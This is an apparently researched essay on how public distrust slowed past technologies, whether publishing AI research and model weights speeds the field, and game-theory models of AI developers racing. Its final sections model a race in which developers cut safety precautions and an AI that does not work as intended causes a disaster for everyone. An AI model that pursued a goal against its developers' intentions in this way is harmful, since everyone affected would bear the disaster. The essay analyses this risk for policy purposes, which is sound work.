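| Recombinant DNA | New germs escaping from laboratories | Public debates and hearings | Funding rules and a city council | Some work stopped for months, then the field grew |
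| Harvard's SCoPEx experiment | Tampering with the climate | Announced balloon flights | Consent of the flight's host | It never flew, but funding for the field grew |
| Cruise's robotaxis | Injuries | Cars on public streets | A state permit | Cruise lost the permit in 22 days and its funding 14 months later |

### Nuclear power

Until the late 1960s, most Americans who fought a nuclear plant lived near it. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had to study each plant's environmental effects itself. The commission stopped licensing plants for 18 months while it complied, and the ruling gave opponents new grounds for objecting.

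Benson (2022) found in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* that construction permit reviews took 14 months on average if the commission issued the permit before the ruling, 40 months if the application was pending at the time, and 33 months if the utility applied afterward. Reviews were already getting longer in the late 1960s, so the ruling cannot explain the whole increase.

Nuclear plants often took longer to license when they faced opposition, even though most objections failed. A 1979 study by Cohen, which Benson summarizes, found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. Yet permits took about 11 months longer when opponents questioned a plant's protection against accidents than in other cases from the same year. Purely procedural objections made no measurable difference, and Cohen attributed the delays mainly to the regulators' own doubts about safety.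 Benson found that operating licenses took 9% longer, or about four months on a 46-month review, when state government participation was one standard deviation higher. He warns that his data cannot establish cause, and opponents may have chosen the most troubled plants. The delays may also have improved safety somewhat, since reactors whose operating license took 10% longer had about 4% fewer reported incidents.

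Secrecy made public distrust of the US Atomic Energy Commission worse. At hearings on reactors' emergency cooling systems in the early 1970s, activists accused the commission of suppressing its own engineers' doubts and intimidating staff who disagreed. The hearings damaged its credibility and contributed to Congress's decision to abolish it.

Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, argue that other causes contributed more to the nuclear industry's decline than the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, which many people blame. About 40% of the reactor cancellations came before 1979. Utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

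Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, then by about 3%. A utility that expected ten more years of 7% growth was planning for demand to double, but at 3% it would rise by only a third. By the early 1980s, utilities had far more capacity than they needed, and interest rates had peaked at around 20%.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in the unpublished paper *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, give the Three Mile Island accident much more weight. They point out that utilities abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. To estimate the total loss, they used a synthetic control, which combines other countries into a stand-in for the United States that followed a similar path before the accident. The gap that opened afterward implies that the United States has about 200 fewer reactors than it would have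 had without the accident.

This method attributes everything that set the United States apart after 1979 to the accident. But a 1978 law had just opened American electricity generation to competition, which left investors rather than customers to pay for cost overruns. The estimate of 200 is therefore probably too high, although the accident may well have been the deciding factor for some of the 32 abandoned reactors.

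High interest rates also made delays caused by opposition more expensive. Suppose a utility had borrowed $1 billion at 15% to build a reactor. Each year of delay from hearings or new safety rules would cost $150 million in interest, three times as much as at 5%. A protest that barely affected a project financed at a low rate could therefore ruin one financed at a high rate.

After the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, the growth of nuclear power slowed more in democracies than in other countries. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) covers 34 countries that have had nuclear plants. In the 15 democracies, yearly growth in the number of operating reactors fell by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors per country, or about 10 to 18 reactors a year in total. In the other countries, it fell by at most 0.3 per country.

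The timing of the American fleet's growth is weak evidence that Chernobyl stopped it. The fleet kept growing after Three Mile Island and stopped after Chernobyl, but the reactors that opened in the 1980s had been planned much earlier. A chart in *Can America build nuclear again?*, from the Washington think tank AEI, shows nuclear output more than doubling by 1990 as plants approved before 1977 came into use. With no orders after 1978, the fleet would have stopped growing at around the same time even without Chernobyl.

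Public fear also helped a competing industry. Makarin and colleagues tracked how each member of Congress voted as the donations they received from fossil-fuel companies changed. After Chernobyl, members cast fewer votes for nuclear power when they received larger donations, a pattern that was absent before the accident. An earlier summary of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, reports that the slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. Governments could give up new reactors more easily when they had another source of electricity and an industry eager to supply it.

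Where local governments have more power, opponents have more places to block a plant. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that decentralized government raises the cost of nuclear and hydroelectric plants in democracies and has a smaller effect on coal plants. American opposition did not prevent other countries from building nuclear plants. China has 58 reactors in operation and approved about ten more a year between 2022 and 2025, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*.

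Public distrust may have slowed the development of nuclear power technology itself. Until about 1970, reactors became cheaper as companies built more of them, and AI Impacts argues that building fewer plants meant fewer chances to learn. It also says that safety oversight raised American construction costs tenfold. Koomey and Hultman give reasons to doubt that oversight caused the whole increase. Some builders started construction with as little as 10% of the design finished, and costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

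### Research that moved elsewhere

In 1999, European environment ministers agreed to stop approving new GM plants for commercial growing, and the freeze lasted until 2004. Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table* (2003) describes a survey for the European Commission that found GM research projects in the EU had fallen by around 80% since 1998. According to the NZ Herald's report on the survey, 61% of private companies and 39% of universities and research institutes had canceled projects.

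The reports disagree about some of the numbers. European Sources Online's *Public hostility scaring biotech companies away, warns Busquin* puts the fall in field trials at 76% and the share of companies and institutes together that canceled projects at 39%. The decline was large in both reports, and it was specific to Europe. The area planted with GM crops was growing worldwide, so a general loss of interest in the technology cannot explain the decline.

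CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reports that the survey attributed the decrease to the unclear legal situation, and that 22% of respondents called legal uncertainty their main reason for canceling projects. Other motives may also have mattered, such as the fear that nobody would buy the food. But a company had little reason to test a plant that it might never get permission to sell, so a freeze on sales also reduced research.

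The freeze outlasted the fall in public support. European Sources Online reports that support for GM crops and food dropped in most EU countries between 1996 and 1999, then stabilized in France and Germany and rose almost everywhere else. Farmers could still grow ordinary crops and shoppers could still buy them, so few voters had an urgent reason to demand that the ministers lift the freeze.

Some research left Europe. After the EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the GM rules also cover gene-edited plants, the largest trader in seed potatoes announced it would move its gene-editing research out of the EU, according to European Biotechnology's *CJEU ruling triggers exodus of EU plant research*. Researchers who stayed were unwilling to run field trials because activists might destroy them. EU law requires public registers of trial locations, which neighbors can use to check on the trials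 but vandals can also use to find them.

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was also open about its plans. Its researchers wanted to release a small number of particles from a balloon and study how they behaved. The results would have helped scientists judge solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The first flight, planned for June 2021 over Kiruna, Sweden, would have released no particles. The Harvard Crimson (2021) reported that the Swedish Space Corporation suspended it under pressure from the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region. The council objected that the project was a "moral hazard", critics' term for the risk that geoengineering will lead people to make less effort to cut emissions.

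The researchers lost the host they needed for the flight, so no legislature had to act to stop it. They suspended the work by August 2023, and Harvard announced its end in March 2024 (Shaw and Stock, *An Update on SCoPEx*). The university's statement gives no reason, but *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment* (Harvey, 2024) attributes the failure to conduct field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents.

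Funding for solar geoengineering grew anyway. SRM360's *Who funds work on solar geoengineering* (2026) counts $214 million in 2021–2025, 11 times as much as in 2011–2015, with another $154 million already committed. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who funds and who pays* (2026), using a different count, also finds a more than tenfold increase, from under $6 million in 2020 to over $60 million in 2025. A British government agency is funding five projects with planned outdoor tests. The new funding makes it look dated to describe geoengineering research as blocked by opposition from scientists and campaigners, as AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) did.

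Some of the new research is less open than Harvard's was. Stardust, a private company, raised $60 million in October 2025 and will not reveal what its reflective particles are made of until it has a patent, according to Heatmap's *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*. A former United Nations official it hired as an adviser recommended "maximum transparency" and later complained that the company was slow to follow his advice. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* lists the status, dates and location of Stardust's tests as undisclosed.

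Stardust's founders set up the company in early 2023, before Harvard gave up on SCoPEx, so the end of that project did not lead to the company's creation. But the contrast shows a danger in punishing only the projects that people can see. Opponents had time to stop the Swedish flight because the researchers had announced it, but they cannot stop a test they don't know about. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, who advised Harvard on the experiment, argue in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (2024) that standardized rules for such research could reduce these tensions. If the rules also applied to companies, openness would no longer put one group at a disadvantage.

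### Projects that depended on one funder

The American supersonic airliner depended on money from Congress. The federal government was paying most of the cost of Boeing's prototypes because the company could not take on the financial risk alone. In 1964, the government had military jets produce 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in about six months, which gave residents an idea of what such an airliner might sound like. Roughly a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms.

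Opponents also warned about airport noise, damage to the upper atmosphere and the cost to taxpayers. In March 1971 the House voted to end funding for the American supersonic airliner, the Senate agreed by 51 votes to 46, and Boeing stopped work. The project ended despite competition from Concorde, which Britain and France were building, and from the Soviet Union's own supersonic airliner.

The vote in Congress was close enough that public hostility may have decided it, but the aircraft might have been a bad investment and failed later even without protest. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, which used a great deal of fuel and could not fly at supersonic speed over most land.

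Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, depended on General Motors for money and on California for permission to operate. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

Cruise's staff did not tell state officials about the dragging when they met the next day. A law firm hired by the company later found that the staff had meant to let a video show it, but a poor internet connection interrupted the playback and nobody mentioned the dragging. On October 24 the state suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company dismissed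 about a quarter of its staff in December.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. Cruise had lost about $3.5 billion in 2023, so General Motors had a financial reason to stop regardless of public opinion. But the suspension had kept Cruise from earning money or improving its service while its main rival, Waymo, expanded. By the time General Motors withdrew, Waymo was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week and had raised $5.6 billion.

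The accident therefore did much more damage to Cruise than to driverless cars in general. Cruise might have lost its permit even if it had given a full account on the first day, since the state also objected to the cars themselves. But its incomplete account gave the state a second reason to act, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

### A moratorium that ended

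In 1974 a group of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments, which join genetic material from different organisms, because they might create dangerous germs. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that became stricter as the risk increased. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health made rules based on these ideas a condition of its grants.

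That did not satisfy everyone in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new laboratory for the research. After public hearings in the summer of 1976, the city council halted the higher-risk experiments for three months and later extended the pause. A board of mostly laypeople questioned scientists on both sides and recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977.

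The field then grew quickly. In 1978, scientists working with Genentech used bacteria to make human insulin, and in 1980 the company raised $35 million in its stock market debut. Cambridge became one of the world's main centers for biotechnology companies. Clear local rules may have attracted these companies, but they might have come anyway because Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were already there.

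The moratorium could end because it was meant to last until a question was answered, and the council accepted the answer. The feared epidemic also never happened. If a laboratory germ had killed people in 1978, opponents would have had a disaster to point to, as opponents of nuclear power did after Three Mile Island, and the Asilomar meeting might now look like an early warning that scientists had not taken seriously enough.

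### When distrust had force

Distrust had the most effect when a project needed something its opponents could influence, such as a license, a launch site or a vote in Congress. It did not always take general hostility to the technology. One Swedish company's decision stopped SCoPEx's flight, while opponents of nuclear power in the United States needed courts and years of hearings.

Visible sites helped opponents slow a technology, because people could object before a project was finished, and so did the existence of substitutes. Europeans could eat ordinary food instead of genetically modified food, airlines could fly slower aircraft instead of supersonic ones, and utilities could burn coal instead of using nuclear power. Insulin made by bacteria was harder to dismiss, because patients would benefit from it and the alternative came from the organs of pigs and cattle.

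Foreign competition did not stop countries from restricting a technology, but it reduced the effect of those restrictions on worldwide progress. Congress ended the supersonic program despite foreign rivals, and European governments froze GM approvals while farmers elsewhere planted more.

Weak finances also made opposition more powerful. Nuclear utilities had too much capacity, Boeing could not pay for its prototypes, and Cruise was losing billions. This makes it easy to overstate the role of distrust, because a company or government may welcome a popular reason to abandon a bad investment. AI Impacts has a related doubt about its own cases, which is that a technology may be worth trillions of dollars to society but much less to the company that builds it, so that little resistance is needed to make the company give up.

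### Which of these conditions apply to AI

| Condition | Training a model | Building a data center | Selling an AI product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a permit or public money | Mostly no | Yes, local permits | Sometimes, as with robotaxis |
| Outsiders can see it early | No | Yes | Usually only after release |
| Society has a substitute | Partly, in existing models | Partly, in existing data centers | Often, in human workers or older software |
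| Opponents' success is hard to escape by moving | No | Partly | Yes, if the law covers everyone who sells there |

Training an AI model meets the fewest of the conditions under which public distrust slowed earlier technologies. Developers don't need a license to train one, and most of the funding is private. AI Impacts notes that a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognize, whereas a data center training an AI model may look the same as one updating a search engine. The taboo that once discouraged geoengineering research is also a poor guide to AI, because it affected a small group of scientists at an early stage, and thousands of people have already built careers in AI.

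Data centers resemble nuclear plants much more closely. They are large, expensive and visible, and they need local permission. Some developers borrow heavily to build them, so delay costs these developers money in the same way. Hundreds of communities have already restricted data centers. But unlike a utility, which had to build its reactor within reach of its customers, an AI company can train a model far from the people who will use it.

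AI products vary in how easily governments can restrict them. A regulator can order a robotaxi off the streets within days, and the company would still lose its San Francisco passengers if it moved to another state. Most chatbots need no permit. A government could require one, as it does for medicines, but customers might still reach a foreign chatbot over the internet.

Critics of the nuclear comparison say that AI pays off too quickly to be held back as nuclear power was. A commenter on the online essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that a company can train and release a model within a year and probably break even a few years later. Politicians would then find it harder to support strict rules, because they would be giving up gains that voters and companies could already see. Rapid growth in AI revenue supports this argument. OpenAI's large losses and the hundreds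 of billions of dollars going into data centers count against it, since that spending needs years of strong demand to pay off. If demand fell short, as it did for electricity in the 1970s, opposition that AI companies can now work around could do much more damage.

Even a slowdown as severe as nuclear power's might reduce the danger from AI by less than it reduced the danger from nuclear power. Building half as many reactors roughly halves the chance of an accident and the amount of waste. But AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case stopping most projects would give little protection if one went ahead.

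## Does publishing research and model weights speed up the field?

The number of developers who could build a dangerous system depends partly on what the leading ones publish. Openness can speed up the whole field, help followers catch up, or do both. If a published technique made every developer twice as efficient, AI would improve faster, but a company with ten times its rival's computing power would keep that advantage. If only the followers learned something from the technique, they would catch up, but the most capable models would improve no faster.

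### What a competitor gains

| What a developer releases | What a competitor can do with it | What the competitor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Methods (how to train the model) | Train a similar model with fewer failed experiments | Computing power, data and time |
| Weights (the trained parameters) | Run and modify the model at once, or train other models on its answers | The data and know-how to build a successor |
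| Results (test scores or a demonstration) | Learn that a goal is achievable | Almost everything else |

A result alone can prompt other developers to try to reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because developers try harder once they know someone has succeeded. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, sometimes with several times less computing power.

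### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness spreads existing knowledge faster, since sharing an algorithm costs almost nothing. The effect of openness on new research is harder to predict. Suppose a technique would cost a company $100 million to discover and would earn it $300 million if kept secret, but only $80 million if competitors could copy it immediately. If the company expected immediate copying, it would have no commercial reason to look for the technique.

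Bostrom lists several reasons why companies might pay for open research even though competitors can copy it. Copying takes time, so the inventor has a short lead. Talented researchers prefer employers that let them publish, and doing original research helps a company understand other people's discoveries. The company may also own something that the new idea makes more valuable. Openness can also save money by sparing researchers from repeating each other's work.

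Some proposals for full research transparency would require every developer to publish, which might therefore speed up or slow down AI development. Bostrom thinks that if one developer voluntarily published its basic research, this would be more likely to speed up development, because other companies could still keep their own secrets and profit from them. He expects the effect to be modest, though.

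Bostrom is more concerned that openness would shrink the leading developer's lead. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can stay close to the front. He imagines an AI system that needs six more months of work on controls after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a one-year lead could do that work and still be ahead, but one with a three-month lead would fall behind. A developer with a small lead could also lose it by using safety measures that reduce its system's performance. Openness could therefore make AI more dangerous even if it didn't speed up anyone's research.

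### The turn to secrecy

When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and OpenAI had made openness part of its brand. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) withheld the model's size, design and training method, the hardware and computing power used to train it, and how the company had assembled its data.

OpenAI withheld technical details from its GPT-4 report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". Both reasons favor secrecy, so readers cannot tell from the report which mattered more. The company said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

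The GPT-4 Technical Report could encourage competitors. It showed that OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Rivals and investors could learn from this that spending more on computing power brought predictable improvements, although nobody could copy GPT-4 from that result.

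The shift to secrecy did not visibly slow AI progress. Epoch AI's capability index began to rise faster about a year after the GPT-4 report. Spending was also growing, and AI might have improved even faster if the leading companies had kept publishing. Still, rapid progress does not seem to require them to share their methods.

### What DeepSeek gave away

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 and of several smaller models. It described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper it later expanded.

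DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, on questions whose answers software could check, such as mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the software scored them. DeepSeek then calculated how far each score was above or below the group's average:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The usual training method needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer is. DeepSeek's method instead compares the model's answers with each other. Suppose four of 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct ones. During training, R1-Zero's score on a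 difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A competitor could learn from this that a model can acquire reasoning skills without human examples of how to reason. The later version of the paper also gives settings such as the learning rate and the number of training steps. But DeepSeek did not release everything needed to repeat its work. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a May 2025 survey, describes many studies that tried to fill the gaps and reached comparable performance with similar training and public data.

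Those studies show that R1's release spread knowledge quickly. They also show that, because the release was only partly open, many teams had to work out details that DeepSeek already knew.

R1 may have benefited from a closed developer's work. DeepSeek trained the underlying model on web pages, and it acknowledges that some of them contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not include these answers deliberately. A company that keeps its weights and methods secret can still pass on some of a model's abilities, because its customers post the model's answers online.

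It is harder to show that R1 sped up progress in the most advanced models. On Epoch AI's index, an updated R1 from May 2025 scored 142.2, while OpenAI's o3, released six weeks earlier, scored 147.3. The record on the index rose 12.4 points in the year after o1's release in December 2024, no faster than its recent trend of about 15 points a year. R1 might have prevented a slowdown, or sped up progress by too little to show in the index.

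### How far open models trail

Epoch AI regularly compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones and collects the results in *Open-weight models*. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports similar estimates from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Ability | Period or date | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
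| General | January 2023–October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| General | January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Cyber | 2026 | AISI | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
| Cyber | October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| Checking furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |

The four-month figure depends on a lenient test. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the record holder was not clearly better. The open model counted as matching the record holder if it won at least 5% of comparisons between randomly resampled scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag grew to six months. The average gap of 8 points also implies a lag of a little over six months, at 15 points of progress a year.

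Open models may be more than six months behind closed ones. They tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Closed developers may also have better models that they have not released.

The lag matters for security because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. AISI calls the risk of misuse from releasing a dangerous model's weights irreversible.

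### Why a short lag is not evidence of faster progress

The lag between open and closed models can stay the same however fast the field advances. Open models could trail by four months whether closed models improved by 8 points a year or by 15.

Much of the learning may also go from closed developers to open ones. If DeepSeek catches up by studying OpenAI's results, the gap narrows, but the most capable models do not improve sooner. Openness speeds up progress at the frontier only if the leading developers learn from open work or work faster because of it. The leaders do follow published research, according to Epoch AI, and they have more computing power to apply what they find.

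Computing power could also explain the gap. Chinese companies build many of the leading open models and have less access to advanced chips. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Anson Ho, who wrote *Keeping up with the GPTs*, suspects that the gap has stayed fairly steady because the difference in computing power has too.

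Finally, the measured lag between open and closed models depends on which companies release their weights. If OpenAI released the weights of its best model tomorrow, the lag would fall to almost zero, even though no one would have had time to learn anything from them.

### Evidence closer to cause

The best evidence that knowledge moves between models comes from distillation, which in AI usually means training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek did this with R1 and several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI gives their scores on a mathematics competition (AIME) and a set of difficult science questions (GPQA):

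| Model | Parameters in use at a time | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text), less than 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for the first stage of training R1's underlying model. But this comparison understates the training needed, because the Qwen models had already been through their own first stage. Smaller models also retain less of R1's ability, and a model can do well on the tested subjects without matching R1 on others.

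Ho cautiously estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold. That would not close the largest gaps. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a company had a tenth of its rival's computing power and distillation made it three times as efficient, it would still have the equivalent of only 30% of its rival's computing power.

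Companies can distill a model whose weights are not public by paying to use it and training their own model on its answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. A developer that wants to prevent distillation may therefore have to restrict who can use its best models, which would also leave the public knowing less about them.

Openness could prevent much duplicated work, since AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. Yet MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research. Nobody knows how much more they would have needed to spend without published work. Copying also takes time. Ho assumes that a new training run takes three months, which alone would account for at least half of a four-to-six-month lag.

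*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) tested whether developers improve more when their rivals are stronger. After adjusting for how good a developer's previous model was at a skill, it found no evidence that stronger rivals predicted a better next model. Developers did improve more in skills where they lagged, but this could be because early gains are easier. The analysis also removed anything that raised all scores in the same quarter, so it could miss the effect of an idea that spread to every developer at once.

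*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) instead uses a model in which a follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. It learns quickly when it is far behind and more slowly as it gets closer. If the leader stops, the follower therefore takes longer to catch up than its original lag would suggest:

catch-up time ÷ original lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is the speed a follower initially gains by learning from the leader, divided by the speed of its own research. If a follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up, u is about 3.9, and learning from the leader supplies about 80% of its initial speed. If it starts eight months behind and also takes 12 months, the share is 58%. These percentages rest on a 12-month catch-up time that comes from a scenario proposed by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, not from measurement. They also cover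 other ways of learning from the leader, such as distilling models or hiring its staff, so they don't isolate the effect of publication.

There is therefore much stronger evidence that openness helps followers than that it speeds up the frontier. Bostrom's guess that openness modestly affects the overall pace still seems reasonable, but nobody has measured the effect.

### Does openness scare investors away?

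Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value, or almost $600 billion, on January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI, and R1 seemed to show that a company could build a competitive model with far fewer of them. Epoch AI's researchers later estimated that DeepSeek had used about a tenth as much computing power for R1 as OpenAI had for o1, though their figure for o1 is speculative.

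The fall is poor evidence about the effects of openness. Investors may have been worried about efficiency or Chinese competition, and DeepSeek could have caused the same alarm by announcing R1's results while keeping its weights secret.

The four largest data-center operators kept increasing their capital spending through 2026, so any cut that the market shock caused was too small or too brief to stop the growth.

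Cheaper AI can increase spending on chips if people use enough more of it. Suppose customers run a million tasks that each need $1 of computing power. If a better method cuts the cost to 10 cents and they run 5 million tasks, total spending falls from $1 million to $500,000. If they run 20 million, it rises to $2 million. By making AI cheaper, open models can therefore be good for Nvidia even when they hurt the companies that sell access to closed ones.

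Those companies have more to fear from free competitors. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion and pays $4 billion to run its models, which leaves $6 billion for research and other costs. If free competitors force it to cut prices by 20% and it sells no more than before, it has $4 billion left, a third less. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that the leading companies' "moat", their protection from competitors, was shrinking. He cited Epoch AI's work, but Epoch's estimate of the general lag has grown slightly, from three months to four.

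Even so, the commercial threat from open models may be growing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the newer open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. Yet Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly in 2026. The investor Tomasz Tunguz argues that open models hold down profits but keep development fast, because closed developers must keep improving to justify their prices. If he is right, openness could reduce the money available for research while giving companies more reason to spend it quickly.

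### Why companies pay for open models

Some companies give models away because they make money from something else. Bostrom's example is a software company that gives its program away and sells technical support. A cloud provider can likewise release a model and rent out the computers that run it.

Companies change their minds about releasing weights when their interests change. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models improved privacy and safety and let outside developers help improve Meta's own models. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights, though it said it planned to offer open versions eventually. Epoch AI also reports signs that Alibaba was moving toward closed releases. Baidu, however, had favored closed models for years before it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5, and it cited DeepSeek as a reason. One company's openness can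 therefore lead a competitor to open its models.

A company can also benefit from openness without releasing its best model. On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scores 150, but not its weights. Releases like gpt-oss-120b can help smaller developers a great deal, but a competitor that already has a better model learns less from them.

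## Do rivals race less when they can see each other's progress?

When a developer releases a model's weights, its competitors can use them. If the developer reveals only how capable its unreleased models are, competitors cannot build anything with that information, but the information may change how hard they compete.

Most researchers study this question with game theory because they cannot rerun the AI race with more or less secrecy. They model what each competitor would do if it pursued its own interest and expected the others to do the same. Depending on the rules of the game, seeing a rival's progress can make the race more dangerous or allow both sides to slow down.

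### A race decided by one choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses once how safely to work, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does not, a disaster hurts every team equally.

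A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. The number e, called enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing. At e = 0 they do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, with µ = 1.5 and e = 1. Team A has a capability of 1.2. The table shows the risk of disaster if Team B is close behind, if it is far behind, and on average over all possible pairs of teams.

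| What each team knows | The winner's safety | Risk if B has 0.9 | Risk if B has 0.1 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | µ ÷ 2e | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Its own capability | Own capability ÷ (1 + e) | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Both teams' capabilities | Gap between the teams ÷ e, at most 1 | 70% | 0% | 52% |

The 70% comes from B's reaction to a narrow gap, because B loses nothing by abandoning all precautions when a disaster is no worse for it than A's success. That would give B a score of 0.9, so A can stay ahead only by keeping its own safety at about 0.3. If B's capability is only 0.1, A can work with complete safety and still win. Information about rivals therefore removes the danger when the gap is wide and increases it when the gap is narrow.

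In this example, the two effects nearly cancel out on average. Letting the teams see each other's capabilities raises the risk only from 50% to 52%. Most of the total increase comes from teams learning their own capability, which raises the risk from 25% to 50%. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Frontier developers now test their models constantly, so the last two rows are the more relevant comparison.

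Lower enmity can reverse that comparison. At e = 0.5, with everything else the same, the average risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 30% if it also knows its rival's. Adding competitors affects the risk more than information does here. With five teams and e = 1, the risk is at least 70% under all three information conditions.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used this model to study a promise by developers to donate part of any enormous profit from AI. Suppose the teams pledge half of the prize and value donated money 60% as much as money they win themselves. Losing then hurts less, so effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. When the gap between A and B is 0.3, A's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.48 and the risk of disaster falls from 70% to 52%. Bova and colleagues also found that companies would rarely want to withdraw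 such a pledge after learning each other's capabilities.

### How much a small lead is worth

In the first model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They modeled two states racing for a dangerous military technology such as powerful AI, with this probability that the first state wins:

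probability of winning = e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. Each state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20.

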